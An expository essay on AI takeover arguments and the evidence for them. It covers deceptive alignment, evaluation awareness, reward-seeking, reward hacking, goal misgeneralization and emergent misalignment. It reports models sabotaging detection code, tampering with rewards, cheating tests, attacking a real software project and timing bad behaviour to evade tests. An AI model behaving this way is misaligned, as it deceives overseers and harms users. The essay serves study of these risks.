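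A pretrained model might therefore get through Ngo's first phase, and perhaps the second. Deceptive alignment is also possible in principle, because a predictor with a long-term goal of its own would have a reason to keep predicting well. But there is no obvious reason training on prediction would tend to produce such a goal, rather than the temporary goals of the characters the model imitates.

### Measurements of situational awareness

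In 2022 there was little direct evidence for the second step. Cotra placed situational awareness on a scale, with simple video-game characters at the bottom. GPT-3 could state, given the right prompt, that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text about its own design. A dog is more aware in some ways, since it knows it is less likely to get into trouble for stealing food when nobody is looking. Cotra expected Alex to be at least as aware as a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading, because Alex would learn from an enormous amount of human feedback and Magma would want it to understand machine learning well enough to do machine learning research itself.

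Ngo and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It correctly answered 85% of a set of two-choice questions about its own design and training, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Some of the questions were very easy, such as whether Frank Sinatra or Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, was more relevant to its development. A model could also do well on many of the others from general knowledge of language models.

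In a second test they showed GPT-4 the opening paragraphs of ten CNN articles and asked whether each could have been in its pretraining data. GPT-4 sorted all ten correctly, accepting those from 2020 and rejecting those from 2023. Guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. After the team removed all information about dates, GPT-4 got six right, for example by using the fact that someone had changed jobs, gave three ambiguous answers and made one mistake. OpenAI may have given GPT-4 its cutoff date, but the model still had to apply that fact to the articles. A deceptively aligned model would need much the same skill to tell training from deployment.

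By 2026, models often raised, unprompted, the possibility that they were being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this in its tests of models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

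The figure is striking, but it doesn't measure how well Mythos 5.2 can distinguish a test from real use. Suppose half of all episodes are tests. If the model also raised the possibility in 90% of real episodes, only about 52% of the episodes in which it did so would be tests. If it raised the possibility in 10% of real episodes, that share would be about 91%. Only in the second case could the model reliably save its bad behavior for real use.

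Anthropic's audits give some idea of how often this awareness affects what a model does. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and an automated judge scored the evidence. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the effect made behavior better or worse, or by how much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic had reported that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. That measure doesn't require any effect on the model's choices,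 so it isn't comparable with the 43% figure.

Models can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose developer had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its statements about being in a test therefore didn't reliably indicate whether it was in one or how it would act.

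Newer models behaved better in the recreated situation. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognizing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Cotra had predicted this kind of dispute. If researchers kept training out bad behaviors until they found no more, optimists would conclude that safety training worked, but a model that had learned to anticipate safety tests would produce the same results.

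The same problem affects the companies' own safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. One of the four supporting arguments relies on the company's tests of the models' alignment. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

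Cotra saw no obvious experiment that both sides would accept. Developers can't safely give a model a real chance to take over, and a capable model might recognize a fake one. Before acting, the model could wait for a sign that would be too hard to fake, such as someone factoring an extremely large number, an example Paul Christiano suggested to Cotra.

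## Whether a model trained on reward comes to seek reward

Cotra thought Alex would probably attempt a takeover whether it came to want reward or something else, but she spent more of her essay on the model that wants reward. Also in July 2022, Alexander Turner, who had proved one of the theorems on power-seeking, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that RL was unlikely to produce such a model. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza and feel no pleasure.

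### What a single update does

Turner's argument starts from how training uses the reward. For a single action $a$ in situation $o$ that earns reward $R$, the policy-gradient update that applied to Alex's keystrokes becomes

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The reward determines only how far the parameters move, and whether the move makes the action more or less likely. The policy itself usually never receives $R$ as an input.

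Suppose a cleaning robot considers one plan at a time and either carries it out or drops it. When the room looks tidier, a person presses a button that gives a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0. The robot carries out a plan with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax + by)}}$$

where $x$ is 1 if the plan puts trash in the bin, and $y$ is 1 if the robot expects the plan to make the person press the button. The parameters $a$ and $b$ set how much each consideration counts. Carrying out a plan changes $a$ by $\eta(R-\bar{R})(1-p)\,x$ and $b$ by $\eta(R-\bar{R})(1-p)\,y$. Let $\eta$ be 1 and the average reward 0.5, and start both parameters at 0, so that the robot carries out half of its plans at random.

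If the robot knows nothing about the button, $y$ is always 0. When it puts a can in the bin, it earns a reward, which raises $a$ to 0.25 and the robot's chance of carrying out a similar plan to 56%. The robot is now more inclined to put trash in bins, but nothing in it represents reward. Turner thought the word "reward" misled people by suggesting something the agent enjoys, and proposed "cognition-updater" instead.

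Turner's essay originally described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. In the robot example, chance alone decided the first action, yet the update created a link between trash and bins that had not existed before. In the corrected version, reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In a later note, Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without a separate planning component, including PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

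### Why Turner expected other goals

Turner argued that selecting policies for getting reward need not produce policies that try to get it. Like Cotra, Turner pointed to evolution, which did not make people care mainly about having descendants. Selection for reward is also selection for everything that goes along with reward, so Turner asked why anyone should single out thoughts about reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red things as strongly as reaching the goal. A robot that always works in a blue room could in principle learn to act for the sake of blue walls.

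Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner pointed out that they assume the agent explores far more than a real one could. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Under the theorems' assumptions, a person would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough.

Turner also thought that an agent would protect the goals it learned early. A robot that already cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to care about the button instead, and that it would then put away less trash. So it leaves the button alone. He thought people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

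Turner expected intelligent agents to have some weaker reward-seeking motives, since if an agent happens to act on the thought "this will be rewarding", the update strengthens that thought. He conceded that most people would probably choose the pleasure without the pizza, unless they were very hungry. He said he had not yet tried to analyze RL that starts from a pretrained language model, as it does in Cotra's and Ngo's forecasts.

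Turner's argument is only partly reassuring about takeover. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked in a footnote that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, so that no one could use it to change the AI's values. This is the older argument about goal-seeking machines, and it leads to Cotra's second branch.

### The exchange between Ngo and Christiano

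Ngo thought Turner went too far, because training that reinforces policies for getting high reward is a good reason to take reward-seeking seriously. But he also said publicly that Cotra had put too much weight on it. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, disagreed with him in the discussion that followed.

Ngo expected reward to be a hard goal to learn, because a policy observes text, video and other data during an episode but doesn't observe its reward. He compared this to people finding it easier to care about their children than about their genes. Christiano didn't think reward was so remote, since some RL methods train part of the network specifically to predict it. He also thought genes were a poor comparison, because a capable model will understand the idea of reward during training, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genes.

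Christiano's main argument was about a causal chain in which the model does the task, people think it did, it gets a high reward, and training then strengthens what it did. Like Cotra, he expected mistaken ratings to favor a model that cares about the evaluation over one that cares only about the task.

The cleaning robot shows how this could work if it can predict what the person will do. In the first episode, the robot puts a can in the bin, which raises both $a$ and $b$ to 0.25. Next it sweeps dirt under the rug, and the person takes this for cleaning and presses the button. That plan has $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so $b$ rises to 0.47 and $a$ doesn't change. Then the robot puts a can in the bin while nobody is watching and gets no reward, which lowers $a$ to 0.03. After these three episodes, the robot acts almost entirely on what it expects the person to reward.

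Ngo asked which goals a model learns first, and the order matters in this example. Suppose $a$ had already reached 4 before the robot learned anything about the button. The robot would carry out bin plans 98% of the time, and one more success would raise $b$ by only 0.009, because there is little left to improve. But sweeping dirt under the rug would still raise $b$by 0.25. Learning the intended goal first therefore protects it much less in episodes where the person can be fooled than in those where the person judges correctly.

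The two also disagreed about what reward would mean to a model after training. Ngo argued that if a policy released with no further training wanted reward, it would have the strange priority of persuading people to add the current episode to its training data. Christiano replied that training would discourage this, because if a policy sacrifices reward to get an episode included, that episode has a low reward and the update makes the behavior less likely. He expected a reward-seeker to act as though the episode would be used for training and to get the highest reward it could. He also expected companies to keep training on samples of real use, in which case reward would still have a clear meaning.

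Christiano argued that if developers have selected a policy that finds creative ways to earn reward across a very broad range of tasks, one of the safest predictions is that it will also earn a lot of reward in a new situation. This prediction didn't require the model to think about reward. Ngo answered that earning reward by doing tasks is quite different from earning it by taking over the training process, and that predicting the second from the first requires a specific hypothesis. He thought that, in practice, one has to reason about a policy's motives to predict how it will behave in a new situation.

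Christiano conceded a good deal to a weaker version of Ngo's objection. A "soup of heuristics", meaning many narrower habits and motives that together do well in training, might earn almost as much reward as a policy that strategically optimizes for it. Training would then do little to favor the strategic policy, and he agreed that the soup doesn't lead to takeover in the same way. He put the probability of reward-seeking at about 50%, as did Cotra, and thought Ngo's arguments worked better against certainty than against that estimate.

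People are the only intelligent agents known to learn partly by reinforcement, and they care about many things besides reward. The strength of this evidence about AI depends on how likely people would have been to turn out this way even if RL usually produced reward-seekers. Christiano thought this quite likely, giving 80% as an example, because evolution could add whatever else it needed to make people care about the world. Another participant put the probability at about 20%. Someone who starts at even odds on whether RL usually produces reward-seekers should then put at most 56% on other goals using Christiano's figure, and at most 83% using the other. Comparisons with human motives therefore can't settle much unless those debating the question agree on how much evolution contributed.

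### Reward within an episode and beyond it

Later in the exchange, Ngo narrowed his objection by separating the motives that could lie behind a high reward.

| What the model ultimately wants | Why it earns high reward in training | Ngo's view |
|---|---|---|
| A long-term outcome other than reward | High reward keeps people from changing its goals | Plausible |
| Reward in the current episode | It wants the reward | Plausible |
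| Reward over the long term | It wants the reward | Doubtful |

Ngo gave two reasons for doubting that a model would come to want reward over the long term. First, a model's ultimate goals should be fairly stable, so a model that learns about reward after it already has goals can more easily adopt reward as a means to them than as a new goal. Second, Ngo thought the idea of reward doesn't extend naturally to larger scales the way "make money" does, so even a model that came to want reward for its own sake would probably want it within the current episode.

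If Ngo was right, the first branch of Cotra's argument works only when an episode is long enough to include a takeover. A month-long project might be long enough, since it would give a model time to acquire money, computers and access if those would raise its final score. Christiano thought a model that wanted reward within an episode might still seize something limited, such as a datacenter. Magma would then train it not to do that, and might end up with a model that seizes power and holds on to it. Ngo replied that a few such incidents would influence the model much less than the rest of training, and might just teach it not to take over datacenters.

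Cotra and Ngo also disagreed about how bad reward-seeking would be compared with the alternatives. Cotra had treated it as close to the best case for a model that acts strategically, because developers would at least know the model's goal. She reasoned that if even this case ended in takeover, less predictable goals would be worse. Ngo strongly disagreed, because a policy might learn human values. Cotra granted that developers could get lucky in this way.

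### Reward hacking as evidence of motive

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing a program that returned the answers the tests expected instead of solving the problem. People call this reward hacking, and many asked Turner whether it proved him wrong. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he argued that it didn't, because the term covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the test. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase its reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates the reward. Turner thought nearly all observed cases were specification gaming.

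Turner's best evidence was an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which gradually led Claude toward altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general urge to tamper, but much weaker evidence about whether a model picks actions because it expects them to score well. Turner acknowledged that no experiment had yet tested for that. He also thought a model's written reasoning couldn't settle the question. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

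But Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that an agent would form other goals before it knew anything about reward, just as people value their friends long before they learn about dopamine. Language models have already been trained on text about reward when RL begins, so they may already have reward-seeking thoughts that the first updates can strengthen. In the cleaning robot example, this means $y$ is available from the start. Turner added that models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and may then behave as they expect a clever AI would. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

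Some people who replied doubted that the distinction mattered much. One thought models like OpenAI's o3 have a motive somewhere in between. In this view, they will do strange things that training never specifically rewarded, as long as these count in some sense as solving the task, and "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Another saw little practical difference between gaming a test and seeking reward, except in the rare case where a model can overwrite the reward directly. A third found literal reward-seeking quite plausible, since many people would probably stimulate their own reward centers if they reliably could.

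The boundary between tampering and specification gaming isn't always clear either. One reply mentioned a model that was told to minimize the time a function took to run and changed the timer to report zero. This was tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the reward function only reads it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a different distinction, between training that reinforces bad behavior because it scores well and a model that cheats on a task it has been given. Either can happen without the other. A model may cheat on a new task without ever having been rewarded for cheating, or learn from faulty ratings to flatter people without regarding this as cheating.

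In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how their work was being scored. A model seeking reward would have this aim, but so would one trying to complete the task as its graders understood it, or one that needed a good score to protect some other goal.

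### A model trained to please reward models

Anthropic built a model in 2025 that comes closer to seeking reward than to gaming particular tests. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers trained this variant of Claude to appease the biases of reward models. They gave it text describing a fictional study of these biases, then used demonstrations and RL to train it to act on some of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. They left other biases out of this second stage.

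As training went on, the model also became more likely to act on the biases that the researchers had held back from that training. For example, it had read that reward models rate poems higher when they end with a verse about the poem itself. No one had trained it to write such verses, but it did so about 85% of the time in one test. It was doing what it believed a reward model would favor, even when it had never earned a reward for doing so.

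The researchers also looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. One feature represented the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short messages formatted as a conversation with an AI assistant, but in only one of the same messages without that formatting. When the researchers suppressed the features related to reward-model biases, the chance that the model would begin the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%, so these features helped cause the behavior.

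The model's tendency to suggest chocolate, by contrast, came mostly from a direct association with recipes, much as Turner would have predicted, and only weakly from the features for reward-model biases. The same model had therefore learned both a specific habit and a more general strategy of pleasing reward models. Because Anthropic had deliberately taught it about the biases and trained it to exploit them, the experiment shows that a model can have such a strategy, but not how often ordinary RL produces one.

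### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to test for reward-seeking in models that were not deliberately trained to please graders. A model that seeks a good grade and a model that aims to do what the developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader by training it on invented documents describing what the grader rewarded. They then compared its behavior after training on documents that described opposite preferences.

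In one test, a version of o3 from late in capabilities-focused training had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete its task. The model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. It often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. A model that cared about keeping promises for its own sake would have behaved about the same in both cases.

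The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training it to reward-hack. The average shift in its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33% to 86%. Højmark and colleagues conclude that RL can increase reward-seeking. This supports Christiano's side of the argument, since a model with only task-specific habits wouldn't change its behavior so much in response to a document about its grader. Pretraining also contributes, because a model must understand what a grader is before it can act on such a document.

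The experiment does not establish why the model follows the grader. Some of the effect could come from obedience, if a model takes the grader's preferences as evidence of what its developers want. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the study's definition of reward-seeking also covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal. These are two of the possibilities Ngo had distinguished, and they imply very different behavior once a model no longer expects to be graded.

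According to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), a common first reaction to o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". That would be the myopic kind of reward-seeking that Ngo had considered plausible. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task, and warns that it may be hard to tell whether the model values the feedback or is using it for something else.

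Later training might have removed the tendency or merely hidden it, but it has not disappeared completely. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are probably underestimates, since a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

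### Different motives behind the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain that the dispute has been so hard to settle because training can't distinguish between agents that have different motives but all earn the maximum reward. They imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. An agent that wants reward will try to do well on both. So will a schemer, which wants something long-term and needs to survive training to get it. An agent with one motive for passing tests and another for getting a high score from the reward model, which is a version of Christiano's soup of heuristics, can do equally well if the two motives have the right weights.

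Other considerations have to break the tie, and they point in different directions. Reward-seeking is a simple goal and, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes, needs no extra reasoning about why reward is useful. A schemer has to do that reasoning, which takes computation, but a great many long-term goals would make a model a schemer. In practice, training also stops well short of maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish RL without trying some of the cheats that would have raised reward, so training never reinforces them. A model with mostly intended motives could therefore keep them even when trained on a flawed reward.

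*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that the same behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release. Developers can look for some of these differences earlier by credibly offering a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out. This makes reward-seekers easier to catch than the models Cotra worried would wait for a real chance at power. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a well-meaning model and a patient schemer would both refuse.

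## Whether many varied tasks produce broad goals or task-bound habits

Cotra's and Ngo's arguments mostly depend on motives that persist across tasks, and both expected training on many different tasks to produce them. Other researchers thought the same training might instead give a model many habits, each tied to the situations in which it had earned reward.

### Heuristics and goals

In his August 2022 version, Ngo distinguished following heuristics, which link a kind of situation directly to a kind of action, from pursuing goals, which means choosing actions for their predicted results. For example, a chess player who always castles early is following a heuristic, but one who castles because an attack on the king is coming is pursuing a goal. You can't tell the two players apart until they reach a position where castling early would lose.

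A network can learn to plan without a separate planning component. Ngo and colleagues cited an experiment with a simple car-racing game in which networks trained by ordinary RL also learned to predict the results of their actions. They took no firm position on how far the networks of the time pursued goals, but they expected networks to do so more and more, because planning makes good use of limited data and developers would choose designs that allow it.

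But a policy that plans doesn't necessarily have broad goals. Ngo and colleagues call a goal broadly scoped if it applies over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unfamiliar situations. A policy could plan skillfully toward whatever each prompt asked for, then drop that goal when the task ended.

### Why a goal might outgrow its task

One argument for broad goals is that training reinforces them more often. Suppose Magma trains Alex on 1,000 kinds of task, with 100 episodes of each. Wanting to trap the opponent's king helps only in chess, so at most 100 episodes can strengthen it. If money, computing time or information is useful in 600 of the tasks, up to 60,000 episodes can strengthen a desire to acquire such things. That desire will also apply to tasks Alex has never seen. But being helpful would also earn reward in most of the tasks, so this argument doesn't favor bad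 broad goals over good ones.

Broad goals may also be simpler for a network to represent. Ngo and colleagues point out that "follow instructions" has fewer parts than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a certain time". InstructGPT learned mostly from English examples but also followed instructions in French.

Abstract goals also have no natural limit. A model might learn to value profit on tasks that involve a few hundred dollars, but the idea of profit applies to larger sums too. Ngo and colleagues compare this to the human desire for approval, which evolved in small groups and now leads people to seek the admiration of millions of strangers or of later generations. A goal could also extend beyond a single episode, since a model could start new copies of itself to carry on, much as people hand down projects that take longer than a lifetime.

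These arguments are weaker for time limits, because training favors results that arrive before a task ends. Suppose Alex can spend the last ten minutes of an hour-long task either finishing it or setting up an investment that pays off next month. Magma scores only what happens within the hour, so the updates discourage the investment. A model whose goal was to make money, with no time limit, would keep losing reward this way until it understood its training well enough to avoid such investments during training.

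### What variety does to simple rules

Cotra argued in the *Appendices* to her essay that varied training makes heuristics less useful. On a narrow set of tasks, a model can do well by repeating what worked before. She thought engineers could conceivably design a narrow set on which following the rule "be helpful, honest, and harmless" always earned the most reward. On a very varied set with many tricky episodes, no short list of rules covers every case. A model would do better by working out how to get the most reward in the current episode, and the advantage of this approach would grow with the share of unfamiliar situations.

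Suppose a rule-follower scores 0.9 on familiar tasks and 0.4 on unfamiliar ones. A planner scores 0.85 on familiar tasks, because planning takes time and sometimes goes wrong, and 0.8 on unfamiliar ones. The rule-follower does better on average when fewer than about 11% of the tasks are unfamiliar. Above that, training favors the planner.

But the planner in this example could be planning toward any goal that earns those scores. In an unfamiliar situation, it could also do well by asking "How can I do what this user wants?" Cotra expected training to favor the question about reward because people sometimes give high ratings to the wrong behavior. Her argument from variety therefore depends on her argument about mistaken ratings. Variety alone favors good planning, and a planner that took a new goal from each prompt would also handle varied tasks well.

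Some researchers hoped variety would make models safer. If raters have different biases, a trick that works on one will fail on another, and their errors might cancel out so that only honesty works on everyone. Cotra agreed that Alex might often be less manipulative if it couldn't tell whether a liberal or a conservative was judging it. But it could look for clues about the rater, and flattery works on nearly everyone. She didn't think variety would make Alex forget that people were training it, or stop it trying to maximize reward.

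In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set out in September 2022, training instead produces shards, which are parts of a network's decision-making that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. In one of their examples, a baby that has enjoyed juice develops a shard that makes it reach for juice in front of it. An adult has many shards, which compete or compromise when several are active at once. Some shards can plan, so they aren't all simple habits. But a model made of shards might care about passing tests while programming and about winning while playing chess, with no single goal behind both. Shard theory still allows for broad goals, since a shard that almost every situation activated would act much like one.

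Cotra took this kind of possibility seriously. In a footnote, she listed arguments that could change her mind, including a stronger case that Alex would carry habits rather than goals from training into use.

### Agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong thing

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games where the reward fit more than one goal, then changed the games to see which goal the agents had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples from other games and from a language model.

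| Setting | What stayed the same in training | What the researchers changed | What the agent or model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a running and jumping game | The coin was at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese was in the upper right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the corner |
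| Maze with a yellow line | The target was yellow and a line | The maze had a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Game with apples, shields and monsters | Episodes ended after 25 steps, with monsters almost always around | Episodes lasted 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters |
| Course of colored spheres | The agent's partner visited the spheres in the right order | The partner visited them in a wrong order | Followed the partner |
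| Arithmetic with unknowns | Every example had two unknowns | The problem had none | Asked the user for the value of 6 |

The CoinRun agents failed even though they had trained on 100,000 different levels. The levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it.

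*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the keys-and-chests game in which only chests earn reward. On a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake will still open chests, so its reward differs little from that of an agent with the intended goal. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it will make long detours for keys it doesn't need, and the difference in reward will be clear. A few levels of the second sort can therefore teach an agent more about its goal than thousands of the first. For Magma, the useful episodes would be those in which a better-informed rater catches dishonesty that would fool an ordinary one. These would be hard to create on any subject that Alex understood better than everyone at Magma.

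It's less clear whether the agents in these experiments were pursuing goals at all. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the path's average probability over agents with various destinations. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the average over "devices", which are pure heuristics in Ngo's sense and in this test choose each move based on what is directly in front of them. On a small grid, efficient paths to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. But the team had scripted these paths to try out the test. It did not run the calculation on the CoinRun agents, and such calculations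 quickly become impractical in complex environments.

Other behavior suggests something closer to habit. Langosco and colleagues altered CoinRun so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of a level. An agent seeking the coin's usual location would have stopped at the wall, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 trials. The agent in the keys game sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already had, because the game displayed them in a corner of the screen. In both cases, a simple attraction to a direction or an image explains the behavior at least as well as a plan.

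In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and several colleagues looked inside a network trained on the cheese maze. They found parts of it that tracked the cheese, and they could partly steer the agent by changing those parts. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, as shard theory would predict.

The agent on the sphere course could observe its own reward, yet it kept following its partner as the penalties mounted and did worse than an agent that moved at random. An agent that had learned to seek reward would have stopped following. Its partners in training had always been right, so it had never needed to check whether following them earned reward.

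The arithmetic example involved no RL. Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, had only ten examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralization because their definition covers any model that can do the intended task but behaves as if it were pursuing something else. The model doesn't need an internal goal, so a habit can qualify. They also noted that they had designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how common such failures are.

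### Seven hundred thousand games

DeepMind had already tested variety at a much larger scale. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, used RL to train agents on 700,000 games in simulated 3D worlds called XLand. The agent received a goal at the start of each game, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. It earned reward for every timestep in which the goal was satisfied, but it never observed the reward. The final agents scored in every test game that a person could solve. They also did well at versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which they had not encountered in training.

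Some of their behavior looks like planning. One agent had picked up a black pyramid and was looking for a way to take it to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Putting the pyramid next to the sphere would also satisfy its goal. The network's internal estimate of the reward from doing so jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

At other times the agents seemed to fall back on general-purpose habits. One agent had to arrange three cubes so that two pairs were close together and the third pair was not. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, apparently without a plan, until they happened to be in the right places, and then left them alone. Stooke and colleagues described such behavior as general heuristics that help in many games without being ideal for any one.

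XLand is evidence against the idea that variety alone creates a broad goal. Its agents had broad abilities and pursued whatever goal they were given in each game. They carried a style of play from one game to the next, but the team reported no outcome that the agents tried to bring about in every game. We can't infer much about Alex from this, because XLand's rewards were exact, its agents had read nothing about how people train AI, and a two-minute game leaves little room for long-term aims.

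### Narrow training with broad effects

Unlike the game agents, language models start with a knowledge of human characters and motives learned from text. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used imitation learning to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When the team then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

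The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the difference came from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it. OpenAI researchers later found a feature inside GPT-4o that helped produce the effect and called it a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

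Anthropic found a similar effect from RL in November 2025. Its researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs where the cheats would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in place when it worked as an agent with tools.

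The same team then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated at very high rates, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. If the reward for cheating had directly created a goal such as beating the graders, permission should have made little difference. The drop makes more sense if cheating without permission had been teaching the model that it was the sort of assistant that breaks rules.

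Bad behavior can also carry over from one task to another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to special-case the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

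Vaid then gave some of the agents a second problem without showing them any teammates' work. When the same conversation continued, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

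The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the effect could carry over only through the text each agent read. The "new task" was also a programming problem with a faulty test. The agents had probably picked up a method, or a belief about what the team allowed, that lasted as long as the conversation. They copied the cheat 96% of the time when the record marked it as accepted, but 68% of the time when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision, which supports the idea that permission mattered. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

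### Broad traits and broad goals

A model that misbehaves in many settings may have a broad goal, meaning an outcome that it pursues across tasks and would sacrifice its current task to achieve. Or it may only have a broad trait, such as dishonesty or recklessness, that affects how it does every task. An embezzler who moves from job to job is adding to one bank balance, while a careless driver takes risks on every trip for no common purpose. A trait can do a lot of damage, but it gives a model no reason to wait for a better opportunity or to protect itself from retraining.

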